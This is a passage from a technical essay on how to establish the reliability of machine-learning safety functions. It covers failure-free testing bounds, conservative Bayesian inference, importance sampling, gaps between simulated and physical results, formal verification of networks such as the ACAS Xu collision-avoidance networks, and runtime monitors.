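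Butler and Finelli also considered testing faster than real time. The expected test time is the time per test, multiplied by the number of inputs in a mission and divided by the permitted failure probability. For a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test, this falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. The approach doesn't help with flight control because it processes ten or more inputs a second. They added that slower systems usually need more computing time per input, and that testers must also work out whether each answer was correct.

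This exception matters for functions such as emergency braking, which may face only a few demands a day. Computers have also become much faster since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their own work, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted.

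Their original paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), put the problem in terms of prediction. An observer who knows nothing about a program watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in eleven chance of lasting another 10,000. It would need to have run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

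Littlewood and Strigini didn't consider such requirements absurd, because even a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They looked for other evidence that could fill the gap, such as the record of a development method. If all n products of a method have succeeded, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product misses its target. Adding such a record to a long failure-free test strengthens the case, but not by the several factors of ten that are missing.

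According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, yet another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Bishop also concludes, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not at a level low enough for avionics.

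One option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that don't allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a large but feasible test. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the required reliability. Other writers have since quoted 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ as the limit of what testing can show, but Littlewood and Strigini say they never set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

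### Conservative Bayesian inference

The main reply to these arguments accepts the arithmetic but starts from a stated prior belief instead of ignorance. Strigini helped to develop it. Bayesian statistics normally requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution. Few assessors could defend a particular shape. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for less, and Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars with only three numbers:

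- ε, the engineering goal, which is a failure rate well below the limit that the assessor wants to claim
- θ, the assessor's confidence before the test that the system meets this goal
- a floor below which the rate cannot lie, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines fail too

Infinitely many distributions fit these three numbers. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the test. If the test produced no failures, this worst case puts the probability θ exactly at the goal and the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, at the claimed limit p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. The confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p after n clean trials is then at least

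θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For 95 percent confidence, this requires approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues ask how far a car must drive to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, whose rate in 2013 was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The ordinary bound gives 275 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 90 percent confident beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. With only 10 percent confidence, the figure rises to 476 million. In this example, the formula matches the ordinary bound when the prior confidence θ is about one half, so a prior belief reduces the testing needed only if the assessor thinks the car is more likely than not to be that safe.

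If the assessor were already 90 percent confident that the forklift's failure rate is 100 times below the limit, the test would need about 151,000 demands instead of 600,000. However long the test is, it cannot support a claim stricter than the goal ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below ε.

The 90 percent confidence needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a simple safety subsystem that avoids machine learning, such as one that stops the car, since engineers can verify this by established methods. They would also consult the record of similar systems. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a confidence of 0.9 requires eight comparable products in a row that are all known to have met the goal. For a neural network with no backup, 90 percent confidence in a rate 100 times better than required would be very hard to defend. Most of the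 reduction in testing therefore comes from evidence about other parts of the system.

A death also greatly increases the mileage the method requires. To claim a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, the formula requires about 186 million miles if nobody dies. After one death, Zhao and colleagues require 3.9 billion miles, whereas the simple bound of 4.74/n would require 1.15 billion. The increase is so large because the assessor's stated belief, with its floor of 10⁻¹⁵, leaves open that a car which meets the goal is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal.

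### Different conditions and incomplete logs

Zhao and colleagues also calculate what happens when a car has completed its 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to use it in another. The assessor then also needs a number for the confidence that the car is at least as safe in the second city as in the first.

| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further clean miles needed there |
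|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80 percent confidence, the second city needs more than twice as many failure-free miles as the first did, because the assessor's strong prior belief applied to the first city and the belief about the second is weaker and indirect. Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles in the first city even increase the number needed in the second, because an extremely good record in the first city makes it more plausible that the city was easy.

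Test records can also leave out details that affect the result. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that count failures without recording their type. In its example, a monitor in a self-driving car either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing something dangerous (a false negative), and each type of failure has its own unknown probability in the model. The assessor is 90 percent confident beforehand that the two probabilities add up to no more than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision.

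If the monitor never fails, every version of the calculation requires the same number of decisions, whether or not it distinguishes the two types of failure. If the monitor fails once, after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, the versions give different results. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure needs roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence. An assessor who knows the type, and believes that neither type can have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, needs about 10¹³. At ten decisions a second, that means 32,000 years of driving instead of 32. If the assessor knows the type but can set a lower limit only on the sum of the two probabilities, no number of correct decisions is enough.

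The more detailed log leads to the stricter answer for a reason similar to the one for the single road death. If the assessor's evidence allows that a good monitor might never intervene needlessly, one needless intervention shows that this monitor isn't of that kind. An assessor whose log records only "one failure" can't see this, so a calculation that looks cautious turns out too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with such a log calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest. Their result is a warning about the method, because their reliability targets are illustrative and they analyse no real fleet.

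### Making rare failures more frequent

Testers need fewer demands if they concentrate on situations in which failures are likely. In importance sampling, they draw dangerous situations more often than these occur in use, and correct for this by multiplying each failure by P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the probability of situation x in use and q(x) is its probability in the test. Averaged over all demands in the test, the weighted failures give an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate, provided that every situation in which the function can fail has a chance of being drawn.

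Suppose the forklift misses people only when they are bent double behind a trolley, which happens in one approach in 1,000, and that it misses one such person in 200. Its overall miss rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁶, exactly the limit. With ordinary sampling, the testers would need about 20 million approaches to estimate this rate to within about 10 percent. If the person is bent double behind a trolley in half of the test approaches, each miss gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the testers get the same precision from 40,000 approaches, a reduction by a factor of 500.

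This saving is risky unless the testers already have good reason to believe that the function doesn't fail in ordinary situations. In the example, the other 20,000 test approaches were of people walking upright, and the forklift missed none of them. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that its miss rate for upright people is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 30 times the limit. The testers also need to know how often people bend double in a real warehouse. If the true share is one in 100, the estimate is ten times too low, and more tests won't reveal the error.

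*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. At each step, the program scores the possible manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles by multiplying how often real drivers make each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it causes a crash. It then picks the most critical vehicle and makes its high-scoring manoeuvres more frequent, while keeping part of its natural behaviour. The program estimates the chance of a crash using a calibrated model of human driving in place of the tested car. The method is therefore likely to be most efficient for cars that have difficulty in the same situations as human drivers, and it may miss failures caused by a blind spot that no human has. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports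 that the simulated traffic reproduces realistic crash rates and types of crash. This supports the traffic model but doesn't show whether the simulated sensors are realistic.

Another technique, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes. The steps towards a crash might be ever smaller distances to the car in front. If there are six steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before, the crash has a probability of one in a million. Estimating the six probabilities takes far fewer runs than waiting for a one-in-a-million event. The technique works only if the steps lead towards the failure, and a detector that misses an object entirely may fail without any such steps.

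The 3/n rule doesn't apply to weighted failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers a replacement bound that holds for a finite number of weighted samples. Like the other techniques, it gives a result for the simulator, and somebody still has to show that it carries over to the machine.

### Simulated and physical results compared

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same driving tests in simulation and with a small physical car on indoor tracks. They also ran mixed-reality tests, in which the physical car drove while a computer inserted virtual objects into its real sensor data. They tested a modular system, which finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them, and an end-to-end system, a neural network that turns camera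 images directly into steering.

| System and course | Physical failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, same course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, room not used in training | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On an easier course, neither system failed in any type of test, and the modular system also passed every run in the unfamiliar room. Simulation was therefore wrong about three of the six combinations of system and course, and its errors included both missed failures and false alarms.

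In the first row of the table, eight failure-free runs in simulation put the failure rate below 31 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the physical car failed in half its runs, so the bound held only for the simulator. When the experimenters gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs both in simulation and on the track. The simulation had therefore failed to reproduce the failures because its sensor data was unrealistic. The simulated car also travelled 30 percent too far for a given throttle setting, but this did not cause the failures. A few runs with a toy-sized car can't give a general error rate for simulators, but they do show that a simulator can hide the perception errors that matter most for a learned safety function.

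Checks of this kind are less common than the amount of research suggests. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies on the difference between simulated and real driving tests. Although 94 percent reported some form of validation or measurement, only 61 studies combined different kinds of metrics, such as sensor data and driving behaviour. Even combined metrics don't show which differences change whether a car passes a test. More realistic images, for example, do not establish that the car would pass and fail the same tests on the road.

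*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a mathematical limit on a related gap, the difference between a simplified mathematical model's prediction and the average prediction of a detailed simulator that includes random effects. The limit holds with a stated probability for every state and command in a given range. It does not cover the difference between the simulator and the physical machine, so testers would still need physical runs like those with the small car.

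### Conditions for a valid bound

Every figure from a failure-free test is valid only if the test inputs are representative of use, the trials are independent, the labels are reliable, the model stays unchanged, and nobody has tuned the model on the test set.

If the forklift's testers left out dusty air, and a tenth of real demands occur in dust, the forklift could pass every test and still miss up to 10 percent of all demands. Importance sampling lets testers change the mix of inputs on purpose, but they need to know the real mix to calculate the weights.

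Repeated or closely related tests inflate n. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect the car's driving policy. Counting 52 failure-free runs gives an upper limit of 5.6 percent on the failure probability, but counting only 4 gives 53 percent.

Salako and Muhammad calculate how doubt about whether test results are independent affects conservative Bayesian inference. As failure-free results accumulate, the guaranteed confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero. A very long failure-free run could mean only that the conditions stayed easy. In a related analysis, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), observing some failures can allow confidence to approach certainty.

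If whoever judges the results notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Labels are especially uncertain when the safety function has intervened. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They assume in their model that the labels are correct.

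After retraining, the model in use is no longer the one that was tested. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification because the function's behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. Even a small update puts the assessor in the same position as a move to a new city. The assessor may believe that the new version is no worse, but needs more test miles to make up for any doubt.

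Tuning can invalidate a bound even when each test is fair. Suppose a team trains 20 models, each with a true failure rate exactly at the limit p, and tests each on a fresh set of 3/p demands. Each model has a 5 percent chance of finishing without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. If the team instead reuses the same test set and retrains after every failure, it can eventually produce a model that passes only because it has learned those cases.

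## Proving properties of a neural network

A test, however long, only samples the inputs that a safety function may receive. Formal verification covers every input in a chosen set. An engineer defines the set and a property that the output must have. A program then tries to prove that the property holds throughout the set by searching for a counterexample, an input whose output lacks the property. The search ends when the program finds one, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

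If the proof succeeds, the network satisfies the property on every input in the set, regardless of how often each one occurs. The proof doesn't apply to inputs outside the set, and it contributes to safety only if the property describes what makes the machine safe.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose the hypothetical forklift has a tiny network that takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each scaled between 0 and 1, and outputs a proposed speed, y, in metres per second. The network has three rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

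| Quantity | Formula | Range found with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Unit h₁ | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0 to 1 |
| Unit h₂ | max(0, x₂ − x₁) | 0 to 1 |
| Unit h₃ | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 to 1 |
| Output y | h₁ + h₂ + h₃ | 0 to 3 |

The last column comes from interval propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit and passes these on to the next layer. The sum inside each unit lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the three outputs add up to at most 3. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation treats the units as if they could all reach 1 at the same time. In fact, h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and then h₂ and h₃ are both 0.

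To tighten the limit, the engineers split the problem on a unit, treating separately the inputs for which it is active (its sum is positive) and those for which it is inactive. If h₁ is active, x₁ is larger than x₂, so h₂ must be zero and y can't exceed 2. The same limit holds in the other case, with the two inputs exchanged. Splitting again on h₃ settles the matter. If h₁ and h₃ are both active, the output is

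y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1

which is at most 1. If h₃ is inactive, y = x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 1. The other two cases are mirror images, so the output never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

A better bound needs fewer splits. When the sum z inside a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the unit's output never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing all three units with their lines gives

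y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 2

This limit is lower than the interval limit of 3 because the formula is written in terms of the inputs, so the terms x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cancel. After one split on h₁, the active case gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 1.5, and the other case gives the same limit. This proves the property with two cases instead of four.

### How the solvers work and what they cost

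Given enough time, an exact solver can always decide whether a ReLU network has the property, because fixing every unit as active or inactive leaves only linear formulas. But the number of combinations to check can reach 2ⁿ for n units, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids such growth in the worst case.

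Their algorithm, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets them violate the ReLU function temporarily, and corrects the violations one at a time. It splits on a unit only after correcting it five times. It also tightens the limits on every variable as it runs, which often shows that a unit can only be active or can only be inactive. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle the rest. They compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a four-hour limit per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers solved three.

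Newer tools rely more on straight-line bounds. The leading one is α,β-CROWN, whose main developers are at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The tool carries linear formulas like the one above through the network and adjusts the lines by gradient ascent, a step-by-step search for the tightest limit. If the limit is still too loose, the tool splits the problem, bounds each part and discards the parts where the property is already proved, a strategy called branch and bound. Most of the computation is matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can handle many parts at once.

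Interval bounds take roughly as much computation as running the network twice. Straight-line bounds take more but are usually much tighter. Neither can guarantee an answer without splitting, and each split can double the remaining work. Proofs can also take much longer for larger input sets. In one test, Katz and colleagues proved in 6 seconds that a network's best-rated output stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.01. Extending the range to 0.1 took 4 hours.

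### ACAS Xu

The test network came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers calculated the advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers have little memory, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values).

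Each network has 300 ReLU units and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests can't rule out a wrong answer between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex.

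| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
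| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Three further checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

The 35 failures of the second property were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may advise continuing a turn even when the intruder is far away. The failure after "weak left" was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

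The queries that finished took about ten days of computing. In the 2025 competition, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds each. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example of how to run the check in the company's commercial deep learning toolbox.

### From single outputs to whole encounters

Each of the ten properties concerns only the network's advice at a single moment. A network could satisfy all ten and still guide an aircraft into a collision over the following minute. To rule this out, engineers have to verify the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's course and the new position becomes the next input.

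Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for two systems that they built themselves on the model of the ACAS X family. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells, each a range of positions and headings.
2. Use a verification tool to find every piece of advice that the network could give anywhere in a cell.
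3. Calculate where the aircraft could be one second later under each piece of advice, and mark every cell that this region touches.
4. Repeat until the marked cells include a near mid-air collision, or until they stop changing.

If the marked cells stop changing and none includes a near collision, the system is safe for all future time under the assumed flight dynamics. The method overestimates which states the aircraft can reach, because it marks a whole cell even if the aircraft could reach only a corner of it. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a collision is possible.

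VerticalCAS, a neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend, was proven to prevent near collisions when pilots responded as expected. For an intruder in level flight, the proof took 52.5 million queries and 5.5 hours of processor time. It still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. Near collisions became reachable when the pilot reacted up to three seconds late, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following the old advice. A rule against repeated reversals solved the problem.

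The proof for HorizontalCAS, which advises turns as ACAS Xu does, took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. It showed that the system keeps the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart, more than twice the 500 feet that define a near collision. This proof was more fragile, and it failed with even slightly looser limits on how fast the aircraft turn until the researchers retrained the networks to give advice earlier and more often. They couldn't prove safety with position errors of 5 percent, or when the intruder flew as fast as the protected aircraft.

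Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the 45 original networks. They made every assumption in the system's favour: perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded the inputs to a grid so they could check each grid point by running the network. Then they worked backwards from all possible collisions, one second at a time, to see whether any could begin with the aircraft out of range of each other.

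Within a minute they found collisions, which still occurred when replayed without rounding. In one, a slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but can't get out of the way in time. A longer range might prevent this. In another, more worrying collision, the protected aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path.

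One group proved such a system safe and the other found it unsafe, but both results can be right because the groups tested different networks over different ranges of speed. Julian and Kochenderfer verified smaller networks at one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the protected aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Bak and Tran allowed 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the protected aircraft and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder, and many of the collisions they found involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. At Julian and Kochenderfer's speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system with the ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. They also proved it safe for every intruder speed when the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but found another collision at 964 feet per second.

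Bak and Tran also measured how easily ordinary simulation would have found these failures. In 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so a run of that size would have about a 93 percent chance of finding nothing. The usual upper bound of 3/n, or two in a million, would still have been correct, since the true failure rate in those encounters is lower. But the testers wouldn't have learned that the system can turn an aircraft into danger, and engineers wouldn't have had the examples they need to repair it.

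### What current tools can verify

Researchers have compared verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

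The results that Kaulen and colleagues list for α,β-CROWN in 2025 show how much the difficulty varies. "Refuted" means the tool found a counterexample.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers, small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 131 | 19 | 100% |
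| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100, images of 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet, images of 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

The share of problems solved measures the tool's performance, not the network's. The tool solved 95.6 percent of the problems for the traffic sign networks, but it never proved that a network would read a sign correctly. In all 43 solved problems, it found a small change to an image that made the network misread the sign.

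The type of network and the size of the input set can matter more than the number of parameters, so the last row does not mean that tools can now verify large networks in general. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel vary, whereas in the vision transformer problems every colour value can change by one step out of 255. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who contributed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems, had removed the easiest ones, so a random selection would probably have given higher shares.

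For image networks, almost all of these proofs cover small changes to one particular test image, and in service the camera never delivers exactly that image. If a tool proves that 137 of 200 test images keep their label under such changes, engineers can estimate what proportion of new images would too, but only by the same statistical reasoning as in a test, and only if the 200 images are representative.

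### Networks designed for verification

Engineers can make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. In the forklift example, interval propagation gave a limit of 3 although the true maximum is 1. Certified training calculates such a limit for inputs close to each training example and adds a penalty if the limit breaks the property. This steers training towards parameters for which the simple calculation is tight enough. It usually makes the network somewhat less accurate, because many networks that fit the data well have loose limits.

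The competition includes a drone controller trained this way, together with a second function whose value must fall at every step for the drone to settle into stable flight. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties for this model and refuted the other 12. The model has only 275 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about networks that process camera images. The 2026 competition included 60 problems under the name "challenging certified training".

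Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior altogether. The system makes many copies of each image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and takes a vote on the network's answers. If one answer wins with a probability of at least p, which must be more than one half, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The formula applies to a network of any size.

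Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies. By the 3/n rule, p is then at least 0.997 with 95 percent confidence, and R is 0.69. If the network gives the same answer for 100,000 copies, R rises only to about 1.0. An image of the size that VGG16 processes has 150,528 colour values. If a change of size 0.69 is spread evenly over all of them, each value changes by less than half a step on a scale of 0 to 255. Dimming a medium grey image of this size by 10 percent is a change of size 19, about 28 times the radius.

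The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the original network. A forklift that relied on it would have to run the network hundreds or thousands of times for every camera image and finish in time to brake.

### Properties that have no formula

For ACAS Xu, "an intruder directly ahead" can be written as a range of distances and angles, but nobody has a formula over pixels for "contains a person". With such a formula, the forklift wouldn't need a trained model. Proofs are therefore much better suited to controllers with a few physical inputs, and to the ordinary code that runs a backup controller or limits permitted actions, than to networks that process camera images.

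The usual workaround is to start with an image that a person has labelled. One set of problems in the competition uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the object after any small change to the image. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 problems and refuted none. Such a proof is closer to a safety requirement than a proof about a label for the whole image. However, it covers only small changes to the images in the set, so it does not cover a person who looks different from everyone in them.

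Another approach describes images by what they show. Researchers train a second network, a generator, to draw a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to a car ahead and four for the surroundings. They attach it to the network that estimates the distance and verify the two together. Engineers can then easily define the input set as "every scene with a car at about this distance". In 2025, three tools solved all 21 problems of this kind, proving 9 properties and refuting 12. The proofs cover only the scenes the generator can draw. If it never draws a pedestrian bent double behind a trolley, the proof omits that case, as an incomplete test set would. Engineers therefore need tests or other evidence that the generator is realistic.

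Some requirements don't need a definition of the object. VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification language that the competition introduced in 2026, can express properties that involve several runs of a network or several different networks. Engineers could use it to require that a braking command never weakens as the measured distance to a person shrinks, or that a compressed network always gives nearly the same answer as the original. Proving such a property doesn't show that the original answer was right, but a violation reveals a definite fault.

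### Weather and movement

Small independent changes to pixels are a poor model of how fog and sunlight affect a camera image. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, and a low sun can saturate a large part of it. Both changes are far larger than one brightness step, but they follow a pattern, so a more specific input set could be based on that pattern.

In one set of such problems from the competition, a generator applies a learned distortion to pictures of handwritten digits, tilting them by varying amounts. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 65 of the 72 properties and refuted 7. In another set, a camera moves or turns inside a room, and the tool proved 94 of 100 properties and refuted 5. These shares are high, but the movements include turns of 0.00025 degrees and shifts of 0.01 millimetres, which is less than a forklift's camera moves whenever the engine vibrates.

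A generator trained on rain or fog would cover larger changes, but the proof would apply only to the rain and fog the generator can produce. Engineers can represent some simpler effects exactly, such as dimming, because one number describes their strength. For other weather in the operating domain, these proofs can't yet replace recorded or staged tests.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

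Most proofs treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers round them. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated rounding error in Reluplex at regular intervals and recalculated when it exceeded one millionth, which made errors less likely but didn't exclude them. The computer that runs the network also rounds, and it may add numbers in a different order or store them with less precision than the computer that found the proof.

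In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of hardware and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Some results differed considerably between the two scorings. NNV, a tool that can use a method with only probabilistic guarantees, reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as proved. All 190 were accepted under exact scoring, but 19 of them counted as wrong when near misses were allowed.

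The 2026 rules are stricter about a counterexample's input, which must now lie exactly inside the input set. The organisers recalculate the network's output with a fixed version of the software. If that output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to penalise another tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference calculation is rounded too and borderline cases can still give a different result when calculated elsewhere.

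Engineers can avoid borderline cases by proving that a network meets a stricter limit than the safety function requires. The forklift network's true maximum is 1 and the limit is 1.5. Suppose the chip stores every parameter with an error of up to 0.01 and otherwise calculates exactly. Each unit's output then rises by at most 0.03, and the proposed speed stays below 1.12. In a deep network, small errors can grow from layer to layer, so engineers must calculate the margin for the actual chip or verify the network in the chip's reduced precision.

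Another solution is to round the inputs, as Bak and Tran do, so that they can take only a finite number of values. The network then behaves like a lookup table, and engineers can check every entry by running it. If they run it on the same chip and software that the machine will use, the check also covers rounding in the chip's arithmetic. This works for a controller with five inputs but not for a camera image, which has far too many possible values.

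A verifier can also contain programming errors. To look for them, the α,β-CROWN team contributed 50 problems in which every property is false and the counterexample is hard to find. Their own tool found all 50 counterexamples. Two other verifiers, NeuralSAT and CORA, reported proofs of 12 and 18 of these false properties, respectively.

Running several independent verifiers would catch some of these errors. It would be safer for each verifier to write out its proof in full, so that a much smaller program could check every step. An assessor would then need to trust only the checker. Researchers have begun to build such tools, and Kaulen and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

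## Detecting inputs and outputs that should not be trusted

Engineers finish their tests and proofs before a machine goes into service, and the results apply only to the conditions covered. A runtime monitor checks the model's inputs, internal signals or outputs while the machine is running, and raises an alarm when the model should not be trusted. The machine then does something safer, usually switching to a backup controller. The monitor does not produce a better output itself, so it helps only if it raises alarms on the right inputs.

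Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | Data it uses | Reason for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain monitor | Sensor readings such as position or weather, sometimes the input too | The machine is outside its stated conditions |
| Out-of-distribution detector | The input, before the model processes it | The input is unlike the training data |
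| Model-error detector | The model's internal signals or output | This model is probably wrong on this input |

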